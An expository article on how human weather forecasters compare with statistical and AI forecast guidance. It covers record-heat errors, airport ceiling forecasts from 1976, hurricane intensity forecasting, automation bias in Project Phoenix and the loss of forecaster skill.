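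The AI models' forecasts were also too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far temperatures went beyond the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If a model's forecasts level off near an old record of 40°C, it will miss by about 1 degree when the temperature reaches 41 and by about 4 when it reaches 44. The physics-based model has no such cap because its equations for the movement of air and heat still apply at 44 degrees.

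The 162,751 heat records in the 2020 sample represent far fewer independent events, because a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points. The records were also only about one in 1,100 of the values the researchers checked. Many of them did no harm, since an unusually mild January night in Siberia counts in the same way as a deadly heatwave.

The study compared computer models with each other and included no human forecasters. It supports the claim that some AI guidance makes larger errors in unprecedented weather, but it does not show that a person would have done better. A weather service could respond by using the physics-based model on such days. A forecaster might make that switch, but a program could also make it whenever the physics-based model predicted a record.

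The results do give forecasters a reason to be careful when AI models agree. The three models tended to make mistakes on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same historical data. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among models with unrelated errors, and combining their forecasts would keep the errors they share.

The findings may not hold for newer models. Each model in the study issues a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimise the average squared error, which tends to smooth out sharp peaks. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer probabilistic models, which produce a range of possible outcomes, but they expect similar trouble with records because those models learn from the same history.

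In hurricane forecasting, the problem varies by model. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but greatly underestimated the strength of storms. Local 10 described its intensity forecasts as worse than a simple baseline drawn from past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a software correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season, but so far it applies only to the model's single forecast, not its ensemble. DeepMind's hurricane model, whose intensity forecasts have been about as accurate as the official ones, was trained partly on records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

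### Low cloud at western airports

Researchers have to score forecasters and guidance on the same cases to find out whether forecasters do better where guidance does badly. Leonard Snellman, by then chief of scientific services for the National Weather Service's Western Region, had such a comparison for airport forecasts. He was worried that forecasters were giving up too much of their work to MOS. Snellman (1977) reported the main results in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, and his colleague MacDonald (1977) published the detailed counts in *The MAN/MOS Program*.

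The comparison covered seven forecast offices and 16 airports from March to December 1976. The forecasters and MOS each predicted the ceiling, the height of the lowest cloud layer that covers most of the sky, using five categories that ranged from 100 feet or lower to 2,000 feet or higher. Three of the categories were below 1,000 feet. When ceilings are that low, pilots may be unable to see the runway in time to land, and an airline that expects them may delay a flight or load enough fuel to reach another airport. Ceilings below 1,000 feet occurred in 1,382 of 27,884 cases, or 5%, so they were rare but still common enough to be used in fitting statistical equations.

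These figures come from MacDonald's counts:

| | Forecasters | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceilings forecast in the right category | 391 (28%) | 150 (11%) |
| Low ceilings forecast in any low category (hits) | 698 (51%) | 262 (19%) |
| Low ceilings missed | 684 | 1,120 |
| False alarms | 529 | 226 |
| False alarm ratio | 43% | 46% |
| Critical success index | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| All ceilings forecast in the right category | 89.57% | 89.58% |
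| National Weather Service score | 67.30 | 66.60 |

Forecasters put 28% of the low ceilings in the right category, compared with 11% for MOS. The difference was greatest in the worst conditions. Of the 254 times the ceiling was at 100 feet or lower, MOS had forecast 2,000 feet or higher 155 times and forecasters had done so 46 times.

The overall scores show almost none of this. Across all ceilings, the forecasters chose the right category 24,977 times and MOS 24,978 times. Forecasting the highest category every time would have beaten both, with 90.37% correct, but would have been useless to a pilot. On the Weather Service's official score, the forecasters were only about 1% better than MOS. Snellman objected that the score missed the differences that mattered in operations, and the counts support his objection. The results for visibility were similar. For low ceilings and poor visibility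 together, forecasters chose the right category 801 times and MOS 337.

The forecasters predicted low cloud 1,227 times, compared with 488 for MOS. More warnings almost always produce more hits, but usually also a higher share of false alarms. The forecasters caught more than twice as many low ceilings as MOS with a slightly lower false alarm ratio, so they were also better at telling which days would have low ceilings.

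MacDonald explained that forecasters had information MOS lacked. They could watch cloud systems form and move on satellite pictures, which were hard to turn into numbers for a model. They knew local effects that the data behind the equations did not fully represent, and they could notice when the numerical model had started from an inaccurate picture of the atmosphere. Snellman gave the example of the San Francisco office, which improved on MOS rain probabilities more than any other in the region during the winter of 1975–76. He credited part of its success to the satellite loops its forecasters could watch continuously. The improvement was 35% in the first 12 hours of the forecast, 20% in the next 12 and 13% in the 12 after that. One would expect this decline if fresh information was responsible, because the clouds offshore now are a better guide to tonight's weather than to tomorrow night's.

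The offices volunteered for the airport comparison, so they may have been keener than most. Part of the forecasters' lead came from a correctable bias in MOS, which forecast low ceilings only about a third as often as they occurred. By early 1977 the Weather Service had changed the system to reduce this bias.

Forecasters' advantage in information has probably narrowed since then too, because the models now use satellite observations. New observations often help both forecasters and models. Over 2021–25, official hurricane track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect. Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because aircraft and other sources supply more data at those times, which helps forecasters judge a storm's structure and gives the models a better starting point.

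### The forecaster's dilemma

The share of correct forecasts made MOS look as good as the forecasters because easy days dominated the count. Scoring only the dangerous days would have the opposite fault, because it would ignore false alarms. Somebody who forecast a low ceiling at every one of those airports every time would have caught all 1,382 low ceilings and outscored every forecaster in the region, despite 26,502 false alarms. This person's critical success index, which counts false alarms, would have been 0.05.

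Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If critics examine only the disasters that happened, a forecaster best protects her reputation by always predicting disaster, even when she thinks it unlikely. Inquiries and newspapers create this incentive when they investigate floods that nobody forecast but ignore forecasts of floods that never happened. Claims that people do better "when it counts" need checking for the same reason, because they are usually based on events that did occur.

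This problem applies to the study by Zhang and colleagues, because they chose their cases by what the weather did. A model that ran three degrees too hot every day would have scored well on heat records. They checked for this in several ways. Over all days, the physics-based model's errors were about as large as the AI models', so it did not gain accuracy on records by forecasting badly the rest of the time. It also forecast about as many records as occurred.

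Another check included only cases in which both the physics-based model and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. Some of these predicted records never occurred, so exaggeration counted against a model. The physics-based model was still more accurate, although the sample was much smaller.

### Rapid intensification

Hurricane forecasters appear to do better than real-time guidance at predicting rapid intensification, one of their hardest tasks. Cangialosi and colleagues examined storms that rapidly intensified in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific from 2023 to 2025. In each ocean, the official forecasts had a higher hit rate and a higher critical success index than the guidance they were compared with.

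DeepMind's model was not part of NHC's real-time guidance in 2023 or 2024, so most of that record concerns older competitors. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, by Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, includes the model in a separate comparison for the Atlantic in 2025. The official forecasts beat it on both measures, and DeepMind's results were close to those of an older physics-based hurricane model. These findings are preliminary and cover a single season.

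The official forecasts had no such advantage over all Atlantic cases that year. Their average error in wind speed 48 hours ahead was 13.1 knots, against 12.3 for DeepMind's model, and at 72 hours both averaged 14.6. Defenders of human judgment have in mind this kind of forecaster, who is about level with the best guidance overall and ahead of it on rapid intensification.

This result is weakened by the choice of storms, because the comparison of hit rates includes only those that intensified rapidly. It can count a false alarm if forecasters expected rapid intensification at the wrong point in such a storm's life, but it leaves out storms that never intensified rapidly. It can therefore easily miss errors like the 2025 forecast for Tropical Storm Jerry, which failed to strengthen as NHC had predicted. Such errors matter to anyone deciding whether to believe the next alarming forecast.

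Another comparison partly answers the objection because it covers cases in which rapid intensification was either occurring or forecast, and so includes some false alarms. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best for the first 36 hours, but some consensus forecasts and regional hurricane models did better after that, though the samples were small.

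Forecasters may have an advantage here even if they know nothing that the models lack. Suppose five models predict that a storm's winds will rise by 10, 10, 15, 40 and 45 knots in a day. The average is 24 knots, which is below the threshold for rapid intensification, although two of the five models clearly predict it. A forecaster who has good reason to trust those two can forecast 40 knots. She has to judge which models suit the storm and be willing to forecast well above the consensus. If her judgment is poor, she will make a large error that the average would have avoided.

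Forecasters did misjudge some storms. They underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico in June 2025, and they made large errors on Hurricane Humberto while it was intensifying rapidly. They still tended to forecast too little rapid intensification in the eastern Pacific. On Hurricane Erin, one of three Atlantic storms to reach Category 5 that year, DeepMind's model had the best forecasts of track and strength for the first three days, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025).

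### Melissa and Otis

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) had predicted that strength almost three days earlier. Melissa was a Category 1 hurricane at the time, and NHC forecasters had never before predicted a Category 5 from a storm that weak. Their intensity forecasts were more accurate than every model's at nearly every lead time. Four days before landfall, their forecast of the storm's position was off by about 11 nautical miles.

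This was a success for human judgment, but it was hardly an override of the kind Meehl described, because the forecasters were more willing to predict such a high intensity after seeing the model guidance. Cangialosi and colleagues write that improved regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles had made forecasters more confident about issuing aggressive intensity forecasts, citing Melissa as an example. The television station KION reported that DeepMind's model in particular gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would intensify rapidly. The forecasters' contribution was to accept an extreme forecast early, when a more cautious office with the same guidance could have waited another day, and to predict the storm more accurately than the models did.

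Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the developer's own account, also claims part of the credit for the Melissa forecast. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote both NHC's verification report and the research paper that *WeatherNext* announces. NHC's praise for the model is therefore not fully independent, though NHC also published the scores in which the official forecasts did better.

Hurricane Otis intensified extremely quickly off the Pacific coast of Mexico in October 2023 and struck Acapulco as a Category 5. Neither the guidance nor the forecasters predicted anything close to that strength. The error in the guidance was so large that a person had more room to improve on it than in almost any other recent storm, but forecasters did not recognise the danger early enough to give people adequate warning. When guidance fails this badly, signs of the failure may be missing or too weak for a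 person to act on.

Better guidance may explain more of the difference between the two storms' forecasts than better human judgment does. Forecasters in 2025 had tools that forecasters in 2023 lacked. The comparison also rests on only two storms, in different oceans, and nobody knows what the 2023 forecasters would have done with the 2025 guidance.

Google DeepMind has since enlarged its ensemble from 50 forecasts per storm to 1,000, partly to capture unlikely but dangerous outcomes. Suppose a model gives a storm a 1% chance of rapidly strengthening to a Category 5. With 50 independent runs, there is a 61% chance none will show it. With 1,000 runs, about ten should. A forecaster could then see that the outcome is possible and watch for early signs of it. The extra runs won't help if the model's odds are wrong. For example, if the model wrongly puts the chance at zero, none of the 1,000 runs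 will show a Category 5.

### How often an override has to be right

Forecasters can be better than guidance on dangerous days and still make the whole set of forecasts worse. Imagine 1,000 temperature forecasts, 20 of them for dangerous days. The machine's average error is 2.0 degrees on ordinary days and 8 on dangerous ones. A person's is 2.1 degrees on ordinary days and 6 on dangerous ones. The averages over all 1,000 days are:

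machine: (980 × 2.0 + 20 × 8) / 1,000 = 2.12 degrees

person: (980 × 2.1 + 20 × 6) / 1,000 = 2.178 degrees

The person reduces the error by a quarter on the days that matter most, but her average error is still larger because she adds a tenth of a degree of error on each of 980 ordinary days.

Forecasts would be better if the machine made most of them and the person took over when she suspected danger. Suppose she takes over on 100 days and 15 of them prove dangerous. She removes 2 degrees of error on each of those 15 days, or 30 degrees in total, and adds 0.1 degrees on each of the other 85, or 8.5 in total. The average error falls from 2.12 to about 2.10 degrees, which is lower than either could achieve alone.

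This result depends on needless overrides adding little error. A forecaster who thinks a day is dangerous will probably change the forecast a lot, so a needless override may add far more than 0.1 degrees of error. If each one adds 1 degree, the 85 needless overrides add 85 degrees, much more than the 30 she removed. The average error rises to 2.175 degrees, and the machine would have done better without her. In this example, she improves the average only if each needless override adds less than about 0.35 degrees.

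A simple formula gives the share of overrides that must fall on dangerous days for the person to break even:

required share = cost of a needless override / (cost of a needless override + gain from a useful one)

If a needless override adds 0.1 degrees of error and a useful one removes 2, the share of overrides that must be useful to break even is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%. If a needless one adds a full degree, the required share is 1 / 3, or 33%. The person in the example had 15%, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. If she overrides the machine every day, her share is 2%, because only 2% of days are dangerous. This is why her average was worse when she made all the forecasts.

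The airport forecasters of 1976 would have met the stricter requirement. They caught about half of the low ceilings, with roughly eight false alarms for every ten hits. In the example, a person that good at recognising dangerous days would override the machine on about 18 days, 10 of them dangerous. Even if each needless override added a full degree of error, she would save 20 degrees and add 8, and the average error would fall to about 2.11. She would catch fewer dangerous days than the person who took over 100 times, but do more good. Most of the Winnipeg forecaster's changes to rain forecasts made them worse, which shows that such selectiveness is hard to achieve several days ahead.

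The size of a change matters as well as its timing. MacDonald described a study of rain probabilities from the winter of 1974–75, when forecasters in the Western Region were barely improving on MOS. The researchers capped how far each forecast could differ from MOS and recalculated the scores. For example, if MOS gave an 80% chance of rain and the forecaster gave 20%, a limit of 50 points changed the forecast to 30%. Scores were best with a limit of about 20 points. Forecasters could usefully depart from MOS by up to 30 points in the first 12 hours, but only by 10 points between 24 and 36 hours ahead.

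On average, then, the forecasters had changed the forecast in the right direction but by too much. The region advised them to start from MOS and depart from it sharply only with very good reason. The following winter, pulling their forecasts back toward MOS no longer improved the overall score. These were everyday rain forecasts, but forecasters could be just as tempted to overshoot on a day that looks dangerous. A fixed limit on departures from MOS would also have ruled out the best overrides, and MacDonald noted that some situations soon proved to justify drastic ones.

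These averages treat a degree of error as equally harmful every day, but the harm usually varies. Forecasting 31°C on a day that reaches 33°C makes little difference, while the same error near freezing can leave a city's roads unsalted. Suppose each degree of error does ten times as much harm on a dangerous day as on an ordinary one. Over the 1,000 forecasts, the machine's errors then do 3,560 units of harm, and the person's do 3,258 even if she makes every forecast herself. She is the better choice once an error on a dangerous day counts about two and a half times as much as one on an ordinary day. A service that compared average errors would still replace her with the machine, because hers is higher, at 2.178 degrees.

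## Automation bias among forecasters

Forecasters can correct bad guidance only if they notice the error and are willing to depart from the guidance. Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act because the automation gave no alert, when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. The best evidence of it among forecasters comes from Project Phoenix, a Canadian experiment in which forecasters did better after losing most of their computer guidance. But other explanations could account for much of that result. Forecasters may also follow guidance they doubt because they expect to be blamed if they depart from it and are wrong.

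### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias largely by studying aircraft cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had none. People with the aid were worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, which the researchers called errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

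Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that experts and novices make both errors, and that neither training nor instructions prevent them.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a more recent review by Romeo and Conti (2025), describes the bias more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Showing that somebody relied on a system too much requires knowing how much reliance would have been right. That was easy in the flight experiment, because the researchers had made sure that the other instruments were correct, but forecasters rarely have an instrument they know to be correct.

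A failed rain forecast in Arizona shows how an error of commission could happen. Green recounts in *Review of the Well-Collaborated but Poorly-Forecasted Weather Event of Late January 2009* that the main US and European models both predicted as much as 2 to 4 inches of rain over the state's higher ground. The Salt River reservoirs were nearly full, so that much rain would have forced their operator to release heavy flows downstream. The forecasters believed the models, and their forecast was wrong. This was automation bias only if they had good evidence against the rain at the time, and they would have needed a strong reason to reject two leading models that agreed.

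Forecasters may have made an error of omission when snow and ice hit the Paris area on 4 and 5 January 2003. Officials at Météo-France, the French weather service, admitted they had underestimated the event, and an official report blamed the limits of the forecasting models. P. Duvergé disputed that account in a commentary for a bulletin of former French weather staff, printed after Met Mar's *Prévision au Canada. Les méthodes traditionnelles supérieures aux modèles* (2002). He argued that forecasters interpret the models' output all the time, but that nobody can forecast temperature to the nearest degree, and near freezing one degree decides whether a road ices over. There was no ice at the Saint-Arnoult toll plaza, but lorries slid across and blocked the motorway on the hill just beyond. If Duvergé was right, the forecasters had no better evidence to act on, so the models' lack of warning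 did not lead them to ignore any. Météo-France revised its forecast late that morning, but the authorities took no notice until about 6 p.m.

Weather guidance always gives a number, so its equivalent of a cockpit alarm that fails to sound is usually an ordinary number on a dangerous day. At the western US airports in 1976, MOS often forecast its highest category of ceiling when the cloud was almost at the ground. Forecasters made that mistake less than a third as often, so most of these MOS errors did not mislead them.

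### Following guidance that turns out to be wrong

A forecaster who follows good guidance will sometimes be wrong, and someone who reviews only her errors could easily mistake them for automation bias. Suppose that on 100 winter nights she and the guidance disagree about whether it will freeze, and the guidance is right on 70 of them. If she always follows the guidance, she will issue 30 wrong forecasts, each on a night when her own judgment was right. If she always follows her own judgment, she will issue 70 wrong forecasts instead of 30.

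To find automation bias in her record, a reviewer has to look for something she could have seen beforehand that distinguished the nights when the guidance was wrong from the nights when it was right. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 nights satellite pictures showed a bank of cloud that the guidance had missed, and that the guidance was right on only 5 of those 20. If she had overridden it on those nights and followed it on the other 80, she would have made 20 errors instead of 30. Bias can explain at most the 10 extra errors, because she would have made 20 even if she had used the satellite pictures sensibly.

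Following AI models on hurricane tracks is a current example of justified deference. In the 2025 Atlantic season, these models beat even the bias-corrected consensus, which Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes as the guidance human forecasters rely on most. A forecaster who follows such a model when she has no specific reason to doubt it is relying on its past accuracy. Some of her forecasts will still miss badly, and each time some older model will have predicted the storm's position correctly.

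People also tend to stay too close to the first number they see, whether or not a machine produced it, which psychologists call anchoring. If MOS gives a high of 61°F and the evidence supports 55, a forecaster may issue 59, but she might have done the same if 61 had been yesterday's forecast or a colleague's guess. An experimenter could separate anchoring from automation bias by showing forecasters identical numbers, half labelled as a colleague's and half as the computer's. Forecasters who moved equally little from both would be anchoring, while staying closer to the computer's numbers than its record justified would suggest automation bias.

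Ordinary verification data cannot distinguish automation bias from anchoring. The official forecasts of autumn 2003 removed only part of the warm error in MOS, which fits both explanations equally well and also fits reasonable caution about how long the error would last. Forecasters also sometimes adjust too much, as those in the western United States did in the winter of 1974–75 when they moved their rain probabilities too far from MOS.

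Forecasters can also reject guidance they should follow. Snellman recalled that when numerical weather prediction first appeared in the late 1950s, many experienced forecasters said it would never produce a decent forecast. In Winnipeg, after the SCRIBE program took over forecasts for days three to five, meteorologists sometimes contradicted it during media broadcasts. Purcell and Carlsen report, on anecdotal evidence only, that these contrary opinions were very often wrong. The meteorologists knew that SCRIBE had biases, but they could not tell from this which day's forecast was wrong. Warning staff only about trusting computers too much could lead to more mistakes of this kind.

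### Project Phoenix

Project Phoenix began with a suspicion that Winnipeg's forecasters had come to depend on models. Jay Anderson, a meteorologist with Environment Canada, wondered whether they relied on the model too much, remarking that when their forecasts were bad, people told them the model was bad. He and his colleagues wanted to find out whether they could still work with pencil and paper, under the conditions of 1972.

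*Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007), the experimenters' own account, describes a two-week test for which the Prairie Storm Prediction Centre in Winnipeg set up a team of three forecasters early in 2001. The team started from SCRIBE's automated text forecast and prepared public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba at noon and in the late afternoon. They could study radar, satellite pictures, surface observations and balloon soundings of the upper air, but could see no model output beyond SCRIBE's text. Their colleagues kept issuing the official forecasts with full access to the models.

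The organisers wanted to know whether people using short-term forecasting techniques could significantly improve on SCRIBE, especially in dangerous weather. The Phoenix forecasters beat SCRIBE by more than expected. They also significantly outperformed the official forecasts, a result McCarthy and colleagues call "a curious twist".

*Met Mar*, a French meteorological magazine, cites a report in the *Winnipeg Free Press* that the Phoenix team scored 4.1 and the regular forecasters 6.5. The score counts inaccurate forecasts of temperature, rain, wind and other elements, so lower is better, and the Phoenix score was 37% lower. These figures passed through two publications, and the *Met Mar* article also differs from the organisers' account. It mentions two forecasters instead of three and says they worked without any help from models, although the team had SCRIBE's text to start from.

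The centre repeated the test a few months later and got the same result. It then turned Phoenix into a training programme, and more than a dozen further groups completed a one-week version. One consisted entirely of senior staff and another of recent graduates. Every group improved greatly on the automated forecasts and beat the official forecasts at least slightly. The groups' advantage over the regular forecasters shrank, according to Met Mar, which reported on the first four runs.

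Luck is an unlikely explanation for so many wins. If each group had an even chance of beating the official forecasts, 12 in a row would do so only about once in 4,096 tries. But repeating the test does not rule out a design flaw, because any unfair advantage in the first test could have carried over to the others.

Patrick McCarthy, a co-founder of the project, later wrote in *Minding the Weather*, a review of a book with that title, that the experiment found forecasters were becoming too dependent on models and that this hurt their performance. There is a good argument for this reading. The regular forecasters had the same kinds of observations as the Phoenix team, and the models as well, and people who use extra information sensibly should not do worse because they have it. A forecaster who sees a cold front drawn on a model's map may stop checking whether the real front is there, whereas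 the Phoenix forecasters had to find it themselves.

Anchoring is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two groups. The Phoenix forecasters also had an automated forecast before they began, so they faced the same temptation to stay near the first number.

### Other explanations for the Phoenix result

The Phoenix forecasters may have tried harder because they knew that the organisers would compare their scores with those of their colleagues, some of whom had to stifle laughter when the experiment began. Later groups also knew they were taking part in a test. In December 1975, Snellman's regional headquarters in the western United States began scoring each office's rain probabilities against MOS and sending out a weekly ranking. According to Snellman, that winter's rain forecasts were the best the region had ever issued to the public. The region had no comparison group, so other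 changes may have helped, but the improvement suggests that competition and regular scores can make forecasters better even when they keep all their guidance.

Unusual talent in the first team is a weaker explanation, because the later groups included both veterans and beginners.

The time that regular forecasters spent reading models may matter more. For example, a forecaster who has two hours to prepare the noon forecast and spends 90 minutes comparing models has half an hour left for radar, satellite pictures and surface reports. A Phoenix forecaster could spend nearly the whole two hours on them. The organisers also put the Phoenix team in separate offices in downtown Winnipeg, where they probably had fewer interruptions.

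If the regular forecasters did neglect the observations, whether this counts as automation bias depends on why. It was automation bias in the psychologists' sense if they had time to look at the observations but felt no need to because the models seemed good enough, and a workload problem if they had no time to look. McCarthy believed they felt no need to. He told the newspaper that models had become very good and that many more people gave greater weight to numbers from a computer than to measurements. The scores cannot show whether he was right, because either cause would produce the same forecasts.

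The Winnipeg office also built the scoring system for Phoenix. The system later took its weights from a 2002 survey of the public, so the first test, in 2001, must have used different ones. The choice of weights could have affected the size of the win, as it would have in the office's later test of longer-range forecasts. But the office scored both sides the same way, so the weights could have favoured the Phoenix team only if its members were better at the elements that counted most, or knew more about what would earn a good score.

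Purcell and Carlsen write that the official forecasts improved considerably after the office began detailed scoring in 2001. They credit both the revival of short-term techniques and what forecasters learned from the scores. This could explain why the Phoenix groups' lead shrank, since their opponents were learning too. It also makes the original result harder to interpret, because part of the improvement came from feedback that regular forecasters had previously lacked.

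Short lead times limit how widely the Phoenix result applies, because fresh observations are most useful for the next several hours. They don't fully explain the result, since the regular forecasters faced the same deadlines with the same radar. Several days ahead, observations alone tell a forecaster much less. SCRIBE's errors on day five were nearly double those on day two, and even the office's best forecaster, with several models to consult, barely reduced its errors at that range. The Phoenix result therefore doesn't show that forecasters would predict the weather several days ahead better without models.

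The experiment is good evidence that Winnipeg's regular forecasters could have made better use of their observations, but weaker evidence that misplaced trust in models was the cause. A cleaner test would add a third group with full access to the models but the same separate office, scoring and emphasis on observations as the Phoenix team. If that group also did worse than the Phoenix team, access to the models would be the likely cause.

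### Unequal blame

A forecaster can also follow bad guidance for reasons that have little to do with trust. In 1977 Snellman observed that a forecaster who departed from guidance and was wrong usually faced criticism, but one who departed from it and was right "seldom is praised". He thought this encouraged forecasters to follow guidance blindly.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a forecaster thinks an override has a probability *p* of improving the forecast and otherwise makes it worse by the same amount. The public benefits on average whenever *p* is above 0.5. If following the guidance brings her neither praise nor blame, she personally gains from the override only when:

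*p* > blame / (blame + praise)

If a forecaster is blamed four times as much for a bad override as she is praised for a good one, she needs to be more than 80% sure that an override will help before she makes it. Suppose she has 100 chances to override, and correctly judges each override to be 65% likely to help. Making them all would improve about 65 forecasts and harm about 35, but she makes none because 65% is below her threshold. The public loses a net improvement of about 30 forecasts.

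Someone studying this forecaster's record would see that she repeatedly issued guidance despite good evidence against it, which fits the definition of automation bias. But she judged the evidence correctly and may not have trusted the guidance. Teaching her to be more sceptical would not change her behaviour. Her managers would have to praise good overrides more, or stop treating a reasonable override as a blunder just because it failed.

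The calculation assumes that a forecaster escapes blame when she follows guidance that proves wrong. Anderson's remark about people blaming the model suggests that this was often true in Winnipeg, and the official report on the Paris snow also pointed to the models. But Snellman was describing what he had seen as a manager and did not measure how often forecasters received praise or criticism. The incentive can also reverse when lives are at risk. A forecaster who agreed with the computer may get little sympathy after a deadly storm that nobody forecast, and fear of such a miss can lead her to issue too many warnings.

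### What forecasters think of AI guidance

Recent research has found little sign that forecasters trust AI guidance blindly, though most of it examines opinions rather than decisions. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 US forecasters for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* between October 2021 and July 2023, before AI weather models entered routine use. Each forecaster reviewed experimental guidance for severe storms or coastal fog. The researchers told 17 of them that the guidance used AI or machine learning, but called it only "new guidance" with the other 12 until the end of the interview.

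None of the 12 forecasters thought less of the guidance after learning that it used machine learning. Several did not care how a product was built as long as it verified well and helped with difficult forecasts. One wanted to know more about the training data. Some were more enthusiastic, and one admitted to probably assuming that a machine-learning product was better than one without it, but added that this probably wasn't the right way to think. Automation bias could begin when forecasters favor a system because of its label, before they have seen how well it performs.

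All 29 said they were open to using AI in forecasting, but forecasters interviewed later in the study had more reservations. Wirz and colleagues caution that some may have hidden their opposition, and that the most hostile forecasters may have declined to take part. The interviewees' worries included colleagues relying on AI products in conditions the products weren't trained for, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025), a presentation that draws together several studies of forecasters.

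McGovern describes forecasters building trust in a new product gradually. They first learn what it does, then explore it away from live forecasting, and finally watch how it performs in real time. Weather services can plan for this last step. *AICON* (2026), a paper on the AI version of Germany's global weather model, reports that forecasters have continuously compared the AI model's output with that of the conventional version and other models since September 2025. The AI model's developers consider this kind of manual evaluation essential before full operational use.

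Forecasters were also reportedly slow to accept machine learning. Harrison and colleagues note in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* that researchers had anecdotally reported this hesitancy and often attributed it to the difficulty of seeing how the methods work.

In a spring 2024 experiment at a US government testbed, forecasters and researchers mildly preferred an older, physics-based kind of model to AI models. They rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and the main US global model, which solves physical equations. All four started from the same estimate of the atmosphere. They gave the physics-based model the highest average rating and judged it best on 11 of 20 days. GraphCast, the highest-rated AI model, came first on 4 days, though its average rating was statistically similar to the physics-based model's.

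The participants preferred the physics-based model more often than it scored better on objective measures. McGovern suggests they liked its more realistic detail. A detailed map looks more like real weather, but it can have larger errors than a smoother one if it puts each storm slightly in the wrong place. The participants may have given too much credit to a forecast that looked familiar. This differs from trusting AI too much, but it could also lead a forecaster to choose the worse guidance.

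Forecasters and researchers at the testbed said that knowing a model's developers mattered least to their trust in it. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), based on interviews with 18 US meteorologists, reports that many AI weather teams have worked without a meteorologist. Forecasters can reasonably ignore who developed a model if they have a long record of its performance. For a new model, or for weather it has never forecast, the developers' knowledge is one of the few things forecasters could check in advance.

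Neither the interviews nor the testbed ratings measured whether forecasters would follow wrong AI guidance when observations contradicted it. *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026) came closer, with two experiments in which 208 and 163 participants repeatedly decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. They had help from an automated forecast that sometimes made mistakes, and how they used it depended on its reliability, its transparency and the kind of error it made. Closing a school is an official's decision, so the findings apply more directly to people who receive forecasts than to those who issue them.

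## Loss of skill when guidance does the routine work

Loss of skill is a decline in a person's unaided ability because automation does the work that exercised it. It differs from automation bias, which is an error in a particular decision. Forecasters have worried about losing their skills since at least 1977, but the usual verification scores cannot show whether they have. Official forecasts kept improving, mostly because the models did, and that improvement could have hidden a large loss of unaided ability. The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine, and the result has several possible explanations.

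### What a forecaster could lose

Suppose MOS forecasts a clear morning at an airport while satellite pictures show fog approaching. A forecaster who can read the pictures but doesn't look at them, because MOS is usually right, shows automation bias, while one who studies them but can no longer tell fog from higher cloud has lost skill. Taking the guidance away would show the difference, because only the first would then forecast well. By that test, the Project Phoenix forecasters in Winnipeg still had their skills in 2001, because they forecast well as soon as they gave up most of their guidance.

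Parts of a forecaster's skill can decline separately. One part is diagnosis, which means working out what the atmosphere is doing now, such as where a front lies or whether a layer of cloud is thickening. Forecasters used to practise it every day by drawing fronts and lines of equal pressure on a map of observations. They still need it to check guidance. Stuart and colleagues describe forecasters laying satellite images over a model's starting conditions to find where those conditions poorly match the actual weather.

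A forecaster also has a mental model, her own idea of how the weather will develop and why. She can use a good one to predict, before seeing any computer forecast, that rain will arrive late because a front will stall over the hills. Without a mental model, she can compare five computer forecasts but has little basis for preferring any of them.

Forecasters can learn how the guidance fails only by working with it. A year with pencil and paper would improve a forecaster's diagnosis but wouldn't teach her a model's typical errors. This knowledge also goes out of date. If the July 2026 correction to the National Blend works, what forecasters had learned about its odd coastal temperatures is no longer useful, though their ability hasn't declined.

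Some of these losses would do little harm. As long as the computers keep running, the public does not need people who can draw tomorrow's pressure map by hand. It would matter much more if forecasters could no longer tell when a model had started from an inaccurate picture of the current weather.

### "Meteorological cancer"

Snellman observed that a forecaster in 1977 could come to work, accept the numerical models and MOS, "put this into words, and go home" without using any meteorology. He called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading. Some managers were talking about limiting forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and leaving the rest to the machine. Snellman estimated that forecasters improved on objective guidance by roughly 10%, and he expected that improvement to shrink as the habit spread unless managers encouraged people to keep contributing.

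Snellman's first evidence was a graph of scores for the national center's 30-hour surface pressure charts from 1948 to 1974. The score, called S1, is based on errors in the pressure differences between places, and lower is better. A forecast that the pressure pattern would not change for 30 hours scored 70 on average. Maps drawn by two analysts from the same observations differed by about 20, so Snellman treated 20 as perfect. The charts improved sharply after 1958 but stopped improving after 1969.

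Snellman gave two explanations. One was that the center had not significantly improved its guidance since introducing a new model in 1966, and forecasters might have needed about three years to learn everything they could add to it. The other was that forecasters might have become so impressed with the model over those three years that they began to contribute less. He thought both were probably partly true.

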